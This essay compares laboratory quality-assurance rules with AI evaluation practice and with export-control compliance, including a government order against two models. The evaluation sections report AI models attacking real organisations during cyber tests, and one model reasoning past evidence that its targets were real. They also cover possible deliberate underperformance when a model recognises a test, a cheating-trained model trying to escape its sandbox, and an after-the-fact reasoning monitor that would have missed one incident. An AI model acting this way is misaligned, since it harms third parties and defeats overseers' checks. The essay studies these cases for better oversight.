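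The FDA found the fraud by comparing the reports with the laboratory's own records; someone who read only the reports would have had little chance of noticing it. The FDA then surveyed other laboratories and found similar problems, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training page for quality assurance staff. It published its rules in December 1978, and they took effect in June 1979 as Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. EPA (1983) announced matching standards for pesticides and toxic substances. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted similar principles in 1981 and revised them in 1997.

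### The quality assurance unit

Under Part 58, every laboratory must have a quality assurance unit whose staff inspect whether a study followed its protocol and standard procedures. For each study, the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct it, according to LegalFix's copy of the text. Because this rule applies to each study separately, a scientist in a small laboratory can inspect a colleague's study while running another.

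The unit follows a study from beginning to end:

1. It keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory, with the substance under test, the start date, the current status, the sponsor and the person in charge. A complete schedule makes it harder to run a study three times and submit only the best result.
2. It keeps a copy of the protocol, the written plan that sets out the study's purpose, methods and measurements.
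3. It inspects the work while it is under way and signs a dated record of what it found. It must tell management immediately about any problem likely to affect the study's integrity.
4. It checks that nobody departed from the protocol or the standard procedures without authorisation and a written record.
5. It compares the final report with the raw data, the original notes and measurements that someone would need to reconstruct the study.
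6. It signs a statement for the final report, giving the dates of its inspections and the dates on which it reported what it found.

The OECD principles distinguish amendments from deviations. An amendment is an intended change to the plan, which the person in charge justifies and signs. A deviation is an unintended change, which staff record and explain. A team can therefore replace a weak test with a harder one without committing a breach, as long as somebody with authority signs the change and the reason for it.

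The study director is the scientist in charge, responsible for how the study is done and how its results are interpreted. If a group of rats gets the wrong dose on day 40, the quality assurance unit makes sure that the error is recorded and that management knows about it. The study director decides whether the results can still be used to answer the study's question, and signs the report. Laboratory managers must provide both a study director and a quality assurance unit, according to an FDA chart comparing the American and OECD rules. Under the OECD principles, they must also ensure that the study director gives the unit the approved plan.

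Most of the time, only the unit inspects a laboratory. The GAO, which audits government agencies for the US Congress, found that the EPA inspected between 51 and 80 of about 1,400 pesticide laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013. Even at the higher figure, an average laboratory would be inspected about once every 17 years. FDA inspectors don't ordinarily read the unit's internal findings, a policy meant to encourage staff to write them candidly (FDA, 2007), but they can ask for written confirmation that the internal inspections took place.

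This system offers little protection when managers don't want to know about problems. Carey Gillam, a journalist who writes about pesticides, describes accusations that LPT, a German laboratory that had a certificate of Good Laboratory Practice, doctored its data.

### The bisphenol A dispute

A well-run study can also use a test that could not have detected the harm. The quality assurance unit certifies that staff followed the protocol and reported the results accurately, but its job does not include judging whether the protocol was good enough.

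Toxicologists argued over this limit in the case of bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. It imitates the hormone oestrogen, and scientists disagree about whether the small amounts people swallow are harmful. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority gave special prominence to two industry-funded studies that met Good Laboratory Practice, and much less weight to many independently replicated studies that did not.

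Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, argued that the regulators had mistaken good records for good science. In their view, the favoured studies relied on outdated measurements and on animals that respond weakly to oestrogen, so a laboratory could document such a study perfectly and still find no effect. They wanted regulators to choose studies by the quality of their protocols and controls and by the sensitivity of their measurements.

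One of the controls they had in mind is the positive control, a group of animals given a substance already known to cause the effect. If those animals don't react, the study could not have detected the effect, so a finding that bisphenol A had no effect means very little.

Two replies appeared in the same journal. One reply's lead author worked for the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association. That reply argued that experts should design safety studies, use standardised and validated methods wherever possible, and make all raw data available for independent review. It also argued that regulators cannot check a study if they have only the journal article, so it was right to give Good Laboratory Practice studies more weight.

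In the other reply, the director of the criticised studies objected that Myers and colleagues had ignored the different purposes of exploratory research and studies that follow official test guidelines. Guidelines specify what a study must measure. Authorities revise them when laboratories have validated a new measurement, which may have come from exploratory research.

I think one side was right that a regulator needs the raw data, and the other was right that having the data does not make an insensitive test sensitive. In 2023 the European authority moved a long way towards its critics when it cut its tolerable daily intake by a factor of 20,000, mainly because of effects on the immune system. Germany's risk assessment institute disputed the calculation.

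For AI developers, the guidelines matter most in the second reply. Toxicology has one set of rules for how to run and record a study and another for what to measure. AI developers could copy the first set almost immediately, but they have no equivalent of the second, because nobody has an agreed and validated test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A developer's quality assurance unit could therefore check whether an evaluation was run and recorded properly, but not whether it measured the right thing. A compliance review of the developer's safety framework leaves the same gap.

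### An AI evaluation under laboratory rules

The main terms translate easily.

| Term | In a toxicology study | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Substance, doses, animals, measurements and statistics | Model version, prompts, tools, attempts per task, computing budget, network access and scoring method |
| Raw data | Worksheets, notes and instrument records | Full transcripts, commands the model ran, network logs, settings files and all scores, including those from discarded runs |
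| Amendment | A signed change of dose | A signed decision to add search tools |
| Deviation | A technician feeds the wrong group | A server fails after 80 of 200 tasks, or a filter stays on by mistake |
| Inspection | An inspector watches a dosing session | An inspector logs in to the test machine, tries the connections it should not have and reads early transcripts |
| Signed statement | Dates of inspections and reports to management | The same, attached to the model's safety report |

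In the biology case, the raw data are the transcripts, not the score of 41. If the testers did everything the protocol required, the unit would sign. But it would first have to confirm that the report described the methods accurately, so the report would state beside the score that the testers used plain prompts and allowed one attempt per task, and the risk manager would see this.

Part 58 covers studies that support an application to the regulator and exempts exploratory work. A developer could likewise send the unit only those evaluations used to make launch decisions or included in reports to the AI Office, and exempt the rest of its research.

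Inspection is harder to copy because an AI evaluation may be over in a day, whereas a rat study can last two years and give an inspector many chances to visit. An evaluation may also leave thousands of transcripts, so software would have to do much of the monitoring while people check the setup and read a selection. If those people checked only that every form had a signature, the quality assurance unit would produce defensive compliance.

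### Anthropic's open internet connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they attack a fictional company's computers to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told them in the prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the machines had internet access.

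Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so it was available. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

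With "no internet access" in the protocol, an inspector could have tried to open a public website from the test machine before the first run. That would have taken a few minutes and exposed the error. Reviewing the paperwork would not have revealed it, because neither company knew the connection was open and both would have signed a form saying it was closed.

Reading a sample of transcripts would have been nearly as useless. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. If the unit had picked 500 at random, it would have had about a 2 percent chance of including any of the six.

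A master schedule might have helped Anthropic after the incidents. Its first search missed a group of transcripts, which it found while gathering material for METR, which is investigating independently. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from those transcripts, dating from January 2026. All four incidents happened in environments built by the same partner, so a complete list of evaluations, sorted by who built the environment, would probably have led Anthropic to the fourth sooner. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

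Laboratory rules also leave less room for misunderstanding between two companies. Under Part 58, a sponsor that hires a contractor must tell the contractor that the work is part of a regulated study, and one study director controls the whole study. A study director at Anthropic would have had to know who was responsible for closing the connection.

The unit would have missed other weaknesses in the same tests. None of the prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the unit would have objected only if the protocol required prompts to specify this. Good Laboratory Practice is designed to make data reliable, while laboratories that handle dangerous organisms prevent escapes under separate biosafety rules. A developer would therefore have to write containment into its protocols.

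### The router in Zero Energy

The setup error at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) harmed nobody, but it changed what a result meant. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, has strong defences and no planted route in. A model starts without login details and has to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models managed this in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in none.

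AISI had intended the models to break into the network's outward-facing computers first. A mistake in the router's settings let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services directly. Zorz quotes this explanation from the technical report in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models in effect started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold.

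This error would have been harder to catch than Anthropic's. An inspector who tried an ordinary connection from the starting machine would probably have found it blocked, because the router wrongly let through only forged ones. The log of the first successful run would have been more useful, because the model had reached the inner network without taking over any computer on the outside. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An inspector with the right skills could have read one log, had the router fixed, and repeated all 12 runs for about $2,000 in model costs.

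AISI handled the error much as Part 58 would require. It recorded the deviation, explained what it changed, and plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. A study director is responsible for deciding what the result still shows. The runs remain good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network once they have a foothold in it, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside.

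Other limits of the test were deliberate. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in a simulated network, and nobody defended the network while the models attacked it. A quality assurance unit would check that the report mentions these choices, but it would have no grounds to object to them.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a laboratory rat, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators, despite countermeasures.

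If a model recognised the biology test and deliberately did badly, the quality assurance unit would still sign off as long as the team had followed the protocol, the transcripts were complete and the report matched them. The unit could raise the deliberate poor performance only if the model had written down what it was doing, and even then a reader might misjudge the text.

Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5 shows how easily an accurate transcript can be misinterpreted. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for the attack. It then reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. A quality assurance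 unit could have verified every line of the transcript in July without correcting the original explanation.

Automated inspection has the same weakness. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the systems were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

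The best remedy I can see is the positive control from the bisphenol A dispute. A developer could train one model to have a dangerous ability and conceal it, then give it the same test as new models. Suppose the risk manager thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and the test passes 95 percent of safe models. A pass should lower that estimate to about 1 percent if the test exposes the control model in 19 of 20 runs, but only to about 16 percent if it exposes the control in six of 20.

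The unit could check that the team ran the control and reported the result, which would turn part of a scientific question into one that an inspector can answer. The control would still be an imperfect stand-in, because a model that learned on its own to hide an ability might hide it better.

Anthropic has run an experiment of this kind, though it tested for bad behaviour rather than hidden ability. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while none of the public models compared with it misbehaved to the same degree. The simulations can therefore detect at least one kind of dangerous model.

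### Partial adopters

Anthropic has come closest to laboratory rules for AI evaluations. In August 2026 it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that it also follows, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these practices, testers should verify before each evaluation that the environment is isolated, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models tend to look outside the test when it doesn't. Each prompt should list what the model may and may not do, phrased as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. A monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds.

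These practices amount to a protocol with inspections, but the same people can run a test and confirm that it is isolated. Anthropic does not describe a separate unit or a signed statement. It has promised more rigorous checks on the firms it hires, and could introduce both as part of those checks.

AISI has published a structured protocol for experiments that try to bring out a model's full abilities, and in October it reported on security changes to its own evaluations. It also set out which technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and offered to help develop them. AISI has a particular reason to want better inspection because it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

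Anthropic's experience with training exercises suggests that a quality assurance unit would need safeguards against people wrongly dismissing its warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to these exercises for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems, and required each repaired exercise to pass a new review. But in some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Part 58 would add a second safeguard by sending the unit's findings to management as well as to the study director, so the director couldn't quietly close a complaint about the study.

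## Export controls and sanctions: where rules leave least room

Nobody at an AI developer can amend a sanctions list the way a study director can sign an amendment to replace a weak test with a better one. US sanctions and export controls bar businesses from supplying certain named people, companies and countries, or require a licence to do so. A company that breaks these rules can owe a civil penalty even if it took care and meant no harm.

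Export controls and sanctions are the purest compliance work at an AI developer. A board may accept a 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model, but it can't set a risk appetite for selling to a company whose assets the US Treasury has frozen.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US sanctions programs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. For each export violation, the statute allows a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. The government has to prove wilfulness only for a criminal conviction.

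Good judgment can reduce a sanctions penalty, but it is no defence against liability. Amazon's 2020 settlement with the US Treasury is a typical case. Its software screened for orders from Crimea, which was under US embargo, but missed an address spelled "Krimea". The gap was unintentional but still led to a violation. The maximum penalty was more than $1 billion, but Amazon paid $134,523 because it had reported the violations itself and the Treasury did not consider them egregious.

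### What a developer has to control

| What | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo need a licence. Since 19 November 2026, so do exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. |
| Model weights | No entry on Commerce's control list. Commerce can still demand a licence by writing to a company. |
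| Technical data | Information needed to develop or produce controlled items, such as an advanced chip design, may need a licence. Published information does not. |
| Paid access to a model | Commerce long held that remote use of software is not an export, but treated it as one in June 2026. Treasury sanctions forbid selling access to blocked persons in any case. |

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the export control list for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally withdrew the rule and deleted the entry, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Weights, which would let a thief run a dangerous model without any safeguards, now have the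 least specific rule, so a developer secures them mainly because of its own estimate of the danger.

The same November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extends the chip controls to some overseas data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold.

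Although the threshold is a number, staff still have to use judgment. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a data centre that avoids asking who owns its customers can still be liable. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick videos or products for users, so staff have to decide whether a customer that says it is training one really is.

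Commerce's position on paid access is the least settled. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would give Commerce power over such access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked it.

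### The programmes the agencies expect

Neither agency requires every company to have a compliance programme, but each considers the programme's quality when setting a penalty. The Treasury's *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019) lists five components of a programme.

| Component | What it could mean at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | The compliance office has enough money and can stop a sale |
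| Risk assessment | Staff work out which products, customers and countries could lead to a violation |
| Internal controls | Software checks new accounts against the lists, and written procedures set out what to do about a match |
| Testing and auditing | Someone independent feeds misspelled names into the software |
| Training | Sales staff learn to ask who owns a customer |

The US Commerce Department's export compliance guidelines list eight elements. Four of them also appear in the Treasury's sanctions compliance framework: management commitment, risk assessment, training and audits. The other four are deciding whether each export needs a licence, keeping records, handling violations, and maintaining a manual.

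The risk assessment in both programmes measures compliance risk. A customer whose owner is on a restricted-party list scores high even if it only wants help with its accounts, while a new company that asks detailed questions about pathogens may score low because it is not on any list. A developer that relied on this assessment to find dangerous customers would miss most of them.

### A foreign researcher who wants the weights

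Suppose one of the two uneasy testers in the biology case is an Indian citizen working in California on a visa. The tester wants a copy of the weights so they can train away the model's refusals and find out what it can do without them. Handing over the copy could be a deemed export, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

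A compliance officer would work through four questions:

1. *Is the tester a foreign person?* Citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not. Someone on a work visa is. For anyone who has changed countries, the rule looks at the "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*
2. *Would this be a release?* A copy of the weights probably is one, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the weights and the design of the model together make up the whole working system. Commerce said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. A tester who sees only the final scores receives hardly any technology.
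3. *Does a rule control these weights for India?* The control list no longer mentions weights. Unless Commerce has written to the company about this model, the answer is no.
4. *Is the person on a sanctions list, or does the company know of a forbidden use, such as a weapons programme?* Screening answers the first part. The second takes some thought, though a safety test is an easy case.

The tester can have the copy without a licence. Establishing that took an identity document, a job description and a search of the lists, and two competent officers should reach the same answer.

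The law doesn't settle whether the company *should* give the tester the weights. A copy on a laptop could be stolen, and if the tester took it home to another country, that would be an ordinary export. Security staff might instead let the tester retrain the model on a company machine that blocks copying. They would have to estimate the chance of theft for any employee, and nationality is a poor predictor of it.

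Excluding all foreign staff as a precaution could also break the law, because US employers may not discriminate based on citizenship more than export law requires. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had combined export checks with its hiring process and put unnecessary burdens on non-citizens. A compliance officer who must follow both laws has much less room to add a safety margin than a risk manager usually has.

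### A customer half owned by listed firms

Suppose a logistics company in Dubai wants to buy access to a model. The company is not on any restricted-party list, but one listed firm owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

If two of a customer's owners are on the Treasury's list of blocked persons, the Treasury adds their shares together. If the total is 50 percent or more, the customer counts as blocked too, and the developer needs a licence to sell it anything.

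The Treasury applies the test at each level of ownership. If a blocked firm owns half of a holding company that owns half of the customer, the customer is blocked, although the firm's indirect share is only a quarter. If the blocked firm owns 49 percent of a holding company that owns the whole customer, the customer is not blocked, although the firm's indirect share is almost half. A risk manager would probably worry more about the second customer.

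Commerce's Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US items. Whether the restrictions also cover companies those parties own depends on the date. Commerce traditionally applied the list only to the companies it named. In September 2025 it issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more. It suspended the rule that November for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries, so the rule's return may depend more on diplomacy than on any change in risk.

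| Who listed the two owners | Paid access to the model | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury, as blocked persons | Forbidden without a licence | Forbidden without a licence |
| Commerce, with the affiliates rule suspended | Not an export on Commerce's traditional view | No automatic need for a licence, but the ownership is a warning sign that staff must look into |
| Commerce, with the affiliates rule in force | Not an export on Commerce's traditional view | Licence normally required |

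A developer that signs a two-year contract with this customer in December 2026 should therefore include a right to stop deliveries if the rule returns.

Staff can easily calculate how much of a company blocked parties own if they know all its owners, but they often don't. Suppose blocked firms own 30 and 15 percent of a company, and a trust with unknown beneficiaries owns another 10. The blocked share is between 45 and 55 percent. If staff think there is a 20 percent chance that the trust belongs to a blocked person, and the contract is worth $2 million, the expected penalty could be as high as $800,000, which is 20 percent of twice the contract's value.

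The company can use an estimate like this to decide how much to spend on investigators, but not as an excuse. If the investigators lower the chance to 2 percent and the trust turns out to belong to a blocked person, the sale was still a violation.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

Developers also refuse some customers they could legally serve. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to organisations controlled by companies from places where it does not offer its models, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and work with intelligence services, and that these companies could use its models to improve their own. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost revenue in the low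 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic turned a risk judgment into a compliance rule with its ownership limit. It decided once that Chinese ownership was too dangerous, and its salespeople can now check a customer's ownership against a fixed percentage. Anthropic's threshold is "more than 50" percent, slightly different from the Treasury's "50 percent or more", so if Chinese firms own exactly half of the Dubai company, they meet only the Treasury's. Anthropic's staff would then have to decide whether those firms control the company in some other way.

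OpenAI's published list of supported countries leaves out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since July 2024 it has blocked developers in unsupported places from connecting to its models. A location check is quick to automate, but users can disguise where they are, and a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary would pass it. An ownership check catches the subsidiary but needs company records that may be old or incomplete.

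### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on one underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

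At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it gave either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter contained no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

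Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, had set up a script to send Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The script lost access at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

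According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), on 26 June Commerce exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the rest of the order, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

| Period in 2026 | Could a foreign Anthropic employee use Mythos 5 without a licence? | Could the same employee use Fable 5? |
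|---|---|---|
| 9 June until the letter | Yes | Yes |
| The letter until 26 June | No | No |
| 26 to 30 June | Yes | No |
| After 30 June | Yes | Yes |

For four days, foreign employees could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but not the safer one. Compliance officers had to enforce this restriction even though a risk manager would be unlikely to have designed it that way.

### What a compliance office can do overnight

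Switching off the models for everyone was the sensible response to strict liability. If 10 million of Fable 5's users were foreign nationals and a hurried nationality check had caught 99 percent of them, the other 100,000 would have kept their access. At $300,000 each, the theoretical maximum penalty would have been $30 billion. No government would collect that much, but a compliance officer with 90 minutes to act could not have recommended the check.

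A developer can prepare for the next order by verifying some customers in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of people would be intrusive and mostly pointless. But hospitals, banks and companies that defend computer networks could certify which of their staff are US citizens or permanent residents, and the developer could keep those accounts running while shutting down the others.

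A developer should also know which of its employees would lose access under an order restricting its model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that such an order can lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worries the government. A developer could make sure that each team monitoring a model for misuse has enough people who would keep their access. It could also hold a drill on a Friday evening to see how long a shutdown takes and who can still work.

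The compliance office can do little about the reasons for an order. Anthropic obeyed the order and disagreed with it publicly. One of its customers, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June to overturn it (The Next Web, 2026). A week later, Commerce had withdrawn the order.

Technical and safety staff seem to have done more than compliance staff to get the models back. Addressing the danger took more than two weeks, compared with one evening for the compliance work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and government researchers tested it. Anthropic admits that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

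Anthropic also promised Commerce that it would report security risks and malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic's compliance staff therefore have new duties that are not in any statute. Anthropic has since hired its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose job includes managing relations with the US government, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

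### A rule or the government's own risk judgment

The order had the form of a rule. Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence, and he cited a statute on emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly.

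Neither fits easily. The regulation concerns military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the order reached every foreign person, including a Canadian working in San Francisco. Harvard Law Review also doubts that answering a prompt releases technology, since users never see the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that someone can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, but export law excludes compiled software from the deemed export rule even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein, by contrast, considered the legal framework plausible on its face but noted that the facts were in dispute.

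Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that no other department had to approve it and that models were assessed elsewhere in Commerce.

If a decision follows a rule rather than a judgment, the same facts should lead to the same result for another company. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Foreign users did not lose access to any of those models. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

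The administration answered that Anthropic had behaved differently. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. If that is accurate, the government had a reason to treat Anthropic differently from its competitors, but that reason concerned trust, for which no published export rule sets a threshold.

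The order is best understood as the government's own risk judgment, imposed as a compliance duty. It may still have been right, since officials may have known things they could not publish, and three days after a launch is a bad time to start writing a regulation. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by the former export control official William Reinsch, argues that such decisions have no clearly right answer. Too little control lets dangerous technology reach adversaries, while too much cuts off the revenue that pays for the next generation of US products and pushes buyers towards foreign ones.

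Officials could still have given developers a limit to check. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules have for decades included published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing category for newly controlled items to tell all developers which abilities concern it. A developer's compliance officer could then look up the limit before a launch, and its risk manager could estimate how close the next model will come to it.

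The government has instead asked developers to let it examine new models for up to 30 days before release, under a voluntary and secret framework. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that path. A compliance officer who lists only binding rules would leave the framework out, but the risk manager should include it because a developer has to estimate the chance of another letter on a Friday evening.
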